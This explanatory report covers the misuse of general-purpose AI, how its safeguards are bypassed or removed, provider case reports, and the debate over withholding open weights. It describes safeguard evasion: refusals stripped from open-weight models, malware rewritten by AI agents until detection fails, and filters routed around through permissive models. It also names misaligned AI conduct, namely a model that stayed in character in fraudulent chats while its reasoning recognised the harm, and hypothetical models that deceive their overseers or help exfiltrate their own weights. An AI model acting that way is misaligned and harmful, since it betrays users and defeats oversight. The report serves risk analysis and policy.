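# Misuse of general-purpose AI and how easily its safeguards can be removed

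## General-purpose AI, misuse and the kinds of safeguard

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding, translating and answering scientific questions. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chess engine is not general-purpose because it only plays chess. Developers make a general-purpose model by training a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, on enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Training adjusts the strength of each connection, and the resulting numbers are called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are stored as files, and anyone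 with a copy can run the model and change it without repeating that expense.

Most people use a general-purpose AI model only through a system that a company has built around it, with a chat window, user accounts, logs and usually some filters. Protections in the model's weights are called model-level safeguards, and they go wherever the weights go. System-level safeguards are part of the surrounding system and stay on the computers of the provider, the company that runs the service.

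The breadth that makes these models useful also makes it hard to confine them to good uses. For example, a programmer can ask a model to find flaws in some code so that she can fix them. An intruder can ask the same model about the same code, perhaps in the same words, and use the answer to break in. In the 2025 final of a software security contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, an ability that would be as useful to attackers as to defenders.

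A capability is dual-use if it serves both harmless and harmful ends. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft of voluntary guidance from the US national standards institute, NIST, that was open for comment until March 2025, applies the term to whole general-purpose models, also called foundation models. The overlap between good and bad uses varies. In computer security it is nearly complete, so a developer who withholds a tool from attackers also withholds it from defenders. Some knowledge about particular pathogens has far fewer legitimate users, so withholding it does less harm.

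### What counts as misuse

Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, the blackout is an accident. If a model gives its overseers confident answers that pass their checks, even though it has information showing that they are wrong, researchers call the problem misalignment, because the fault lies in the goals or habits the model acquired in training. In misuse, the model may do exactly what the user asked. These risks can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of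 the laboratory.

Their definition of misuse is narrower than the one above, since it covers only harm that goes against the developer's wishes. That limit is sensible for a company guarding its product, but it fits published weights less well. Someone who downloads a model, retrains it to write fraudulent letters and sends them has arguably become the developer of the new version, so his use of it doesn't go against the developer's wishes. Under the wider definition, he is still misusing the model.

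Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse. They consider future AI agents with general intelligence, and hold that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle other techniques need not. The same difficulty exists on a small scale, because a model that reliably carries out its user's instructions is more useful to a swindler as well as to an accountant. To help the accountant and refuse the swindler, the developer has to train the model to put some rules above the user's wishes.

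A definition of misuse based on intent is clear but awkward to apply. Suppose a public-health scientist asks a model to explain the main weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues use a very similar request as an example of an answer that is helpful in one setting and harmful in another, because the same information serves education, defence and the planning of an attack. The scientist is not misusing the model, because she wants to fix the weaknesses. An attacker who asks the same question and acts on the answer is misusing it. If the scientist handles her results carelessly and someone is harmed, that counts as an accident under this definition. Carelessness with pathogens could do great damage, but a definition that included every risky inquiry would cast suspicion on most virologists.

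The provider sees the question but not the purpose behind it. Security testing raises the same problem: a company may hire specialists to break into its own network, and their work is legal only because of a contract that the model was probably never given. Safeguards therefore have to rely on substitutes for intent, such as the topic, the wording, the account's history or the user's credentials. Any rule based on these will turn away some honest people and serve some dishonest ones. Better engineering can improve this trade-off but not remove it, and how many errors of each kind to accept is a policy decision.

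### Forms of access

How much control a provider keeps depends on how it lets people use the model. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights. Users type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the provider's computers receive every request and send back every answer.

Some providers also sell customisation. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model further on them, a process known as fine-tuning, then runs the new version for the customer. The provider keeps the weights, but the customer's examples influence how they change. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that several of the experiments in which further training brought out harmful behaviour used such services.

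An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can run it on their own or rented machines, alter it and pass it on. Journalists often call such models "open source", but this is usually inaccurate because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves. Some also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models, though these do little to stop someone who already intends a crime. Publishing weights has large benefits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI".

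Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that is an open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded will remain.

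Finally, a thief or a disloyal employee can take the weights of a hosted model. This resembles publishing the weights, but is worse because the stolen model may be among the most capable in existence and its developer will have had no chance to prepare it for release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025. That is limited reassurance, because they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

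### The safeguards and what each depends on

Developers can try to prevent misuse before training by leaving harmful material out of the training data. A model trained without detailed material on a dangerous subject is less useful to someone who wants to do harm with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update*, an interim instalment of the same international survey, that this filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers must find the harmful material, in many languages, in a collection too large for anyone to read, and separate it from what honest users need. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering procedure that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training that followed, but removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss,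 was ineffective. Developers have also tried unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a finished model. Shah and colleagues think dependable unlearning is not yet possible, and warn that it may damage good uses too much to be practical.

Training a model to refuse requests changes how it responds but doesn't remove its knowledge. In the standard method, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights so that it gives more of the kind of answer they rate highly. Developers add adversarial training, in which they write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. Both methods depend on the developer having anticipated something like the request a user eventually makes, and on nobody changing the weights afterwards.

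Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic runs classifiers on its servers that can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Google screens images that customers send to Anthropic's models on its cloud service for suspected child sexual abuse material. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that act while a model is in use, lists these examples and notes that Google does not disclose its classifiers' thresholds and that Anthropic has not published a full list of its refusal categories. This secrecy may hinder attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the filters are. A filter works only if it sits between the user and the model and the harm is visible in the text or image it checks.

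Monitoring works over a longer period. The provider keeps records of use, has software or staff check them for signs of abuse, and closes the offending accounts. Security researchers have found experimental malicious programs that contact a hosted AI service while they run, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a provider can disrupt these by suspending the attacker's account. This safeguard works only if the provider can see the use and the banned user can't return under another name. It also sometimes catches the wrong people, since a researcher testing a model's safety can look much like an attacker.

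A provider can vet its customers' identities and reserve its most dangerous capabilities for organisations it has checked. Some developers already do this for products in computer security and biology. The checks must be sound and must cover the person using the model. They often do not cover that person when one company builds a product on another's model. For example, *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI does not directly enforce age verification and leaves compliance to the customer organisation.

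Developers combine these measures in the hope that one layer will stop what another misses, which they call defence in depth. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but filters, monitoring and vetting share a weakness because they all require the provider to control access to the weights. Casper and colleagues call external safety tools trivial to disable for anyone who runs the model independently. The table compares each safeguard across the four forms of access, and its last row covers the provider's power to correct mistakes afterwards.

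| Safeguard | Hosted chat or programming interface | Paid customisation of a hosted model | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | In place | In place, though the customer's examples may add some knowledge back | In place at release; further training can add knowledge back | As in the hosted original, with the same exposure to further training |
| Training to refuse | In place, open to bypass | Further training can weaken it; the provider can screen the examples | Open to removal | Open to removal |
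| Filters on requests and answers | Provider runs them | Provider can keep running them | Only if the person running the model wants them | None |
| Monitoring and bans | Provider can do both | Provider can do both, and inspect the training examples | None over private copies | None |
| Vetting of users | Possible | Possible | At most before the first download | None |
| Later repair or withdrawal | Possible for all users at once | Possible for all users at once | Only for users who choose to update | None |

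A company can also run an open-weight model as a hosted service, and it can add filters and close accounts like any other provider. But users can avoid those restrictions by downloading the same model and running it themselves.

### Removal, bypass and what the model can still do

"Breaking" a safeguard can mean either bypassing it or removing it. Bypassing, commonly called jailbreaking, means getting a harmful answer from a model whose safeguards are still in place. Removal means changing the model so that the safeguard no longer exists in that copy. Safeguards can be bypassed in both hosted and open-weight models. Removing a safeguard requires a way to change the weights, so it mainly concerns models whose weights are public or stolen, though paid customisation is a partial exception.

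A bypass on a hosted service leaves traces in the provider's records, and the provider can close the gap for everyone once it learns of it. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model needs doing only once, because whoever does it can give the stripped model, a copy whose refusals are gone, to people who could not have made it themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute describes the process as quick and cheap. Further training for an innocent purpose can also unintentionally bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before.

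Removing a model's refusals makes it answer more requests but does not by itself improve its answers. Capability is what a model can do, and willingness is whether it will do it when a user asks. Willingness here is shorthand for trained behaviour and implies nothing about motives. Refusal training changes willingness, while the selection of training data changes capability. Refusals on a subject protect little if the model has no useful knowledge of it. If the model has expert knowledge, refusal training may be the only safeguard in the weights that keeps a malicious user from obtaining it. Developers therefore need to test a model's capability before publishing it. OpenAI trained versions of its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach the level that its safety policy classes as high capability. Such a test has to include an attempt to teach the model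 more, since further training can add harmful abilities as well as remove refusals.

The effect of a capable model that complies with harmful requests depends on what a malicious user could have done without it. Uplift is how much more that user can achieve with the model. Researchers estimate uplift by giving one group the model and another a substitute, such as ordinary internet access, and comparing how well the groups do at the same task.

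Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. Each release raises that baseline, so a series of additions that each look acceptable can add up to a large increase in total risk, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

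## Recorded misuse and what it costs

Most public knowledge of AI misuse comes from the companies that run hosted models, which publish some of the cases their monitoring uncovers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases of hacking, fraud, surveillance and misuse in biology. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to how common misuse is or what it usually looks like, but they show in detail who misuses a model and what results.

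### Cyber operations

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run software, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that the company attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology firms, financial companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude Code did 80–90% of the work of the intrusions, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press summary.

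By 2026 Anthropic's investigators were finding that spies, criminals and lone activists worked in the same way. A Russian-speaking espionage group, which they link to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It focused mostly on people in Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service, but it also sought drone technology, copying the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stealing the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People still chose the targets, but the group had automated much of the routine work, including the upkeep of its malicious software. When a security product began to detect one of its programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the product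 no longer detected it.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, were less selective. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the victim to pay. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract the data of roughly 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, the attackers went from the first stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The attackers also said they could control home electric car charging for an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

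In the clearest example of what one person can now do, a French speaker targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. This person then built a service that let visitors search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. It drew on tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers. Other thieves had stolen most of the data earlier.

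Anthropic's investigators say none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched machines and deceptive emails, as earlier attackers did, but needed much less labour for each attack.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for trends across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted each user's actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. Most users had the model help them prepare for attacks, with 560 using it to help write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, and their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques a user employed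 was a poor sign of skill. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same work.

The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts whose activity they could reconstruct in detail, which may favour heavier users. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the harm observed or possible, so a user can score highly without having attacked anyone. The change in what people asked for is somewhat stronger evidence because it does not depend on the score, though it too comes only from accounts that Anthropic caught. Requests for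 help with finding accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing, a common way of getting in, fell by 8.6%.

### Biology and the problem of intent

In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute.

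Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. They banned the accounts behind it, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then routed sensitive questions to more permissive models. The line of research continued even though the filter had stopped the application, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of it.

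Anthropic describes four more biological cases, and its filters did not stop the work outright in any of them. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to the company's weakest ones, and Anthropic judges that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Another user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The last two cases concerned toxins, which also have medical uses. The filter let most of that work through by design, since it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

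Anthropic does not assert that any of these people intended harm. They are working scientists, and the company banned some of them only for disguising their location to get around its regional restrictions. A scientist might do this just because researchers in her country cannot otherwise buy the service. If misuse is defined by intent, none of the five is an established case.

A scientist can contribute to a weapon without knowing it, and an AI provider reading her messages would see only what she believes about her work. Anthropic's investigators give the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them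 ordinary civilian science. The company does not present its cases as evidence that an attack is imminent, and measuring how much a model adds to what such scientists could do anyway would take controlled trials.

### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. The Russian one aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have controlled a supposed research institute there, the Social Research Center, and to have hired local staff who did not know whom they were working for. They also made fake leaked documents and audio clips. In one clip, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this (Johnson 2026,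 *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered editors articles on the conflict between Iran and the United States. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which few people liked or answered.

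OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact and seldom gives more than a 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The ratings reflect how far the material spread, which is easier to observe than whether it changed anyone's mind. The Bolivian denial is good evidence that officials took the rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people in La Paz believed it.

It is also doubtful how much of this success was due to AI. Local employees, not ChatGPT, produced much of the Social Research Center's published material. OpenAI says both campaigns closely resembled campaigns from before AI, but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". Some of those workflows were office work. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses, which gave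 OpenAI an inside account of their operation.

AI makes it easy to write text in bulk, but this seems to do little without an audience that already trusts the channel. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fabricated news sites. Most drew almost no readers, and Anthropic gave the campaign a 2 on the Breakout Scale, the Brookings Institution's six-category measure of reach. It gave a 4 to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that had a daily outlet on a single radio station. In June 2026 OpenAI found no meaningful spread from a China-linked campaign against American data centres.

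### Surveillance and weapons

Some of the people in Anthropic's cases worked for governments. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks and can compile a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools for identifying and profiling people online, and one of them claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Anthropic closed 16 accounts in that case. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling, but the company's safeguards let through many requests to write the surveillance software.

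An official might call such work lawful policing, and defining misuse by intended harm leaves open whose idea of harm should count. The Malian case is easier to judge than most because the consultant designed the platform to bypass Mali's own rules on court orders.

Anthropic also reports six cases of work on conventional weapons or military procurement and intelligence, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to work on software for a guided rocket and carried out a live test. In the cases that involved building weapons, the people already had the hardware and expertise and used the model to write code.

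### Terrorism and mass violence

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, keeps a list of publicly known cases in which people planning or committing terrorist, extremist or other mass violence got practical help from AI. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress, reported that by July 2026 the list had more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

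The link between AI use and deaths is an association, and showing that AI caused the deaths would require knowing what each attacker would have done without it. A man who already owns a gun might ask a chatbot for the opening hours of the building he later attacks. A search engine would have given him the same answer, but his victims could still be included in the total. Another plotter might get from a model the one piece of knowledge he could not find anywhere else. The total does not distinguish between these cases. It also depends heavily on a few large attacks, so a single massacre can add more to it than a dozen failed plots in which AI played a bigger part.

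The list may also be too short, because it can include only cases that became public. Investigators may take months or years to find an attacker's conversations and bring them before a court, and they will never find some of them. Help also doesn't have to be technical. A chatbot that encourages a lonely and angry person over many weeks could matter more than one that answers a practical question, and that influence is much harder to establish afterwards. There are therefore errors in both directions, with no reason to expect them to cancel out.

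### Fraud and sexual images

The largest fraud in Anthropic's September report involved a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles users saw were AI characters running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. Users had to pay to keep chatting. Hired workers handled video calls and other checks that a suspicious user might ask for. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Some of these conversations were with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

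The 25,000 figure counts people who talked to a machine, and Anthropic does not say how many of them paid or how much. National complaint figures, such as those the FBI collects on internet crime, do record money lost, but they rely on reports from victims, who often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. They also leave out anyone who never discovers the deception.

A sexual image made without consent is itself a harm, whether or not anyone loses money. In January 2026 regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into Grok, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users had been asking it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million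 sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first limited the function to paying users and then, after the images had spread, announced a block on such edits of real people.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and works to have them taken down, assess each item they find. They identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The count depends partly on where the analysts look, though a change in their search habits could hardly account for growth on that scale. It also has an advantage over AI companies' reports, because analysts who start from the videos rather than from user accounts can find material from models that people run privately.

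### Two kinds of cost

Misuse takes money, time and skill, exposes the attacker to arrest, and harms the victims. If an attack comes to require less money, time, skill or risk, the total harm can rise, because the attack may do the same damage to each victim but reach many more of them.

Anthropic argues that AI has cut attackers' costs while leaving the likely rewards much the same, so that victims who were once too poor or too obscure to bother with become worthwhile. For example, a small firm that would pay a ransom of $5,000 is not worth attacking if breaking in takes a skilled team two weeks, but it is if software does most of the work in an evening. One Russian-speaking criminal sought much more, between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, for about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim.

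The evidence that attacks now take less time is strong, but the evidence that they cost less money is thin. Anthropic's investigators could see how long some intrusions took, and several lasted only hours. But they had no matching group of attackers without AI to compare them with, and their statement that such campaigns would once have needed whole teams is an expert judgement. The 80–90% figure from the 2025 espionage case describes how much of the work the model did, not how much less the attack cost, and the remaining decisions may have needed the most expensive people. Some attackers did not pay for the AI. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, so the use was charged to the keys' owners.

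Companies mostly measure the harm to victims by counting records and organisations, which is a poor measure. A bank can replace a stolen card number in a few days, but a national identity number is much harder to replace, and leaked political opinions cannot be made private again. The data the activist took included about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, with users' political opinions among them.

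Even failed attacks burden defenders. In the past, once a security company learned to recognise a malicious program, its makers had to spend time building another. Anthropic believes that, "at least in theory", the Russian-linked group's automatic rewriting of its tools reverses this, because attackers can now replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. The company gives no figures on how often the attackers managed to do so.

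Providers have to pay for investigators and filters, and they must keep removing banned users who return under new names. Some of the burden also falls on legitimate users. Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biological questions on its strongest models, and many of the people who ask them are honest researchers. The table sorts the figures by how reliable they are.

| Who bears the cost | Counted | Estimated or claimed | Missing from these reports |
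|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Duration of some intrusions | Share of the work that AI did in the 2025 espionage case | Money spent per attack, with AI and without it |
| Victims | Organisations entered; people who talked to the fake dating profiles; abuse videos that analysts assessed | Sexualised images from Grok; the 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases that the activist took | Total money lost; lasting harm to people whose data or images spread |
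| Defenders | None | Anthropic's view that attackers can outpace detection | Staff time and spending |
| Providers | Accounts closed in some of the published cases | Part of the rise in risky accounts that better detection may explain | Cost of investigations; honest users turned away |

### Misuse that providers cannot see

The surveillance platform in Mali uses AI models that run locally, on computers in the country. Anthropic's ban meant the consultant could no longer use the company's AI for programming, but the platform kept working and Anthropic could not stop it. If the consultant had used an open-weight model on a private machine from the start, no provider could have closed an account or published the case.

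The main bias in the record is that providers find misuse in the requests that pass through their own computers, so nearly everything they publish concerns hosted models. A count of their cases therefore cannot show whether people misuse hosted models more than open-weight ones. It would be just as wrong to assume that there is a vast amount of hidden misuse because nobody can see it. Evidence about private use has to come from other sources, such as computers that police seize, malicious software that security researchers collect or images that turn up online.

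Even with hosted models, each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. The dating studio used Claude for conversations, a second company's model for suggested replies and a third company's model for pictures. A provider that saw only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Providers also can't see what happens to most material after it leaves their service, and Anthropic relied on public reporting and data from other companies to judge how far the influence campaigns had spread.

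A company that employs many investigators and publishes what they find will also seem to have a worse problem than one that does neither. Publication also serves a company's interests. Anthropic's report devotes a long section to rivals who trained their models on Claude's answers without permission, and much of the harm from that falls on Anthropic itself. Apart from one such case, the company found no misuse of its most capable models in the period. That could be because its safeguards were strong, because fewer people had access to some of those models, or because it failed to notice misuse.

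Many of the people in these cases used a hosted model by inventing identities, disguising their location or stealing other customers' access, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. The hosted model must have offered them something worth the risk of discovery. People who were satisfied with an open-weight model had no reason to take that risk, and the providers' reports would not include them.

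## The case for withholding the weights of dangerous models

Nearly all the misuse on public record involved hosted models, so the provider could at least close the account once it noticed. Some researchers and officials want providers to keep that power over the most dangerous models, by persuading or requiring developers not to publish the weights. Few of them object to open-weight models in general. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of this view. It argued that open release had mostly done good until then, but that some highly capable models expected soon might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should find other ways to share those models.

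The argument for withholding a model's weights has five premises: (1) anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards built into them, (2) the model keeps its capabilities when they do, (3) nobody can undo the publication, (4) some of the model's capabilities seriously increase the harm that malicious users can do, and (5) society cannot adapt fast enough to prevent that harm. All five must be true of the same model, so the argument can succeed for one release and fail for another.

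### Removable safeguards and surviving capability

The main safeguard left in published weights is usually refusal training. People with access to the weights can often reverse it easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 publication *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wrote the same month that refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model and that no developer has publicly shown a convincing remedy.

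Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer can protect it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) ranks selecting training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which testers have full access to the weights, so they can measure the worst a modified copy could do.

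Advocates of withholding reply that filtering the training data works only if dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. A model can do most jobs well without knowing virology, but a good programming assistant has to recognise security flaws. Hadley makes the same point about chemistry, arguing that a model trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. A determined user may also be able to teach the model some of what the developer left out. But if a developer can show that its filtering works in biology, the case for withholding that model on biological grounds becomes much weaker.

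Hadley accepts that models sometimes perform measurably worse once their refusals are removed, and that removal is less certain to succeed on the largest models. Large models also need expensive computers. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston for the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that equipment for one leading open-weight model costs £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent, which few lone attackers can afford.

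But removing the safeguards would have to damage a model severely to make it harmless, and only one of the many people who can attempt it has to do it well. The expense is also modest for organised crime. The Russian-speaking criminal who demanded at least $1.5 million from a single victim could have rented the computers for more than two years with one such payment. Hadley foresees a cheaper option for everyone else, a paid service that runs a model without safeguards from a country that tolerates it. The police could then at least look for an operator, customers and payments, none of which exist when a group runs the model on its own machines.

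### Publication as a permanent act

UK AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" because the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, repair safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. In December 2023, CyberScoop reported on a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which found that developers cannot reverse a fully open release and that users can then change the model beyond the reach of any enforcement authority.

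A developer can shut off a hosted model after releasing it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and so disabled both models for every customer worldwide. No government order could shut off published weights in this way. Thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they relied on, which helps explain why people value open-weight models.

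One objection is that a published model may not stay dangerous forever, even though its release cannot be undone. Models quickly become outdated. Developers can stop downloads of a harmful model and offer a safer and better replacement, which UK AISI lists among the available measures, and most users will switch to it. In computer security, defenders also fix the flaws that an old model can find, which makes it less useful to attackers.

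Attackers don't need the newest model, only one that is good enough for their purpose. If a model published today could help someone make a pathogen, it could still do so in ten years, on cheaper computers. Well-run networks eventually fix old software flaws, but human biology can't be patched in the same way. The fact that published weights can't be recalled is therefore a stronger argument for withholding them in biology than in computer security, although many organisations leave machines unpatched for years and would also stay exposed to an old model.

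Even a developer that thinks a model is probably safe has a reason to offer it as a hosted service before publishing the weights, because publication can't be undone. As an invented example, suppose a six-month delay costs users $100 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the model has an ability that would lead to $50 billion of damage if the weights were published, and that six months of hosted use would reveal any such ability. The delay then avoids an expected loss of $500 million, five times its cost. This result depends heavily on nobody else publishing an equally capable model in the meantime. If a rival does, the delay costs just as much but prevents much less damage.

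### Serious harm and slow adaptation

Everything so far would also be true of a model that could do only trivial harm. The case for withholding weights also requires that the model could help malicious users do serious harm they could not otherwise do. Advocates of withholding usually have in mind biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems.

Sceptics answer that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, and that a lack of knowledge seldom stops terrorists, who have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model with its safeguards removed, running on a private machine, fits that description well and leaves no account or log with any provider. He also thinks sceptics wrongly look for a single decisive piece of information,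 when small contributions can add up over a long conversation. A model might correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt and make an isolated person feel that someone takes the plan seriously.

That account of how a model could help a lone attacker is plausible, but it supports withholding weights less than it seems to, because encouragement and small corrections don't require an exceptionally capable model. People can already download models that provide both, and would still have them if the next model were withheld. The argument for withholding is much stronger when the new model can do something that published models can't, and when the possible harm is so large that even a small increase in its probability matters.

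Even a serious new danger might be manageable if society had time to prepare. Pedestrian casualties in Britain rose as cars spread, then fell as people changed roads, vehicles, laws and habits. Open-weight models can help society adjust in this way, because defenders use them too. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommends keeping a healthy mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

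Advocates of withholding reply that society may adapt too slowly. Adjusting to cars took decades, while UK AISI thinks defenders have only a short time to prepare between a capability's appearance in hosted models and its arrival in open-weight ones. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and a country can't build vaccine factories in a few months. If this is right, the purpose of withholding weights is to give defenders time to prepare, and it does little good unless someone uses that time. It also implies that a developer should say what would have to change before it would publish the weights. A rule with no such condition rests on the assumption that society will never adapt, a much stronger claim that advocates have not tried to establish.

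### What the advocates ask for

UK AISI lists not publishing high-risk systems as one option among several, and does not ask for a general ban. The other options include releasing a model in stages, observing its use at each stage, and learning who the users are before giving them fuller access. The institute describes its ratings of these methods as its technical researchers' best guesses and says none of the methods guarantees safety.

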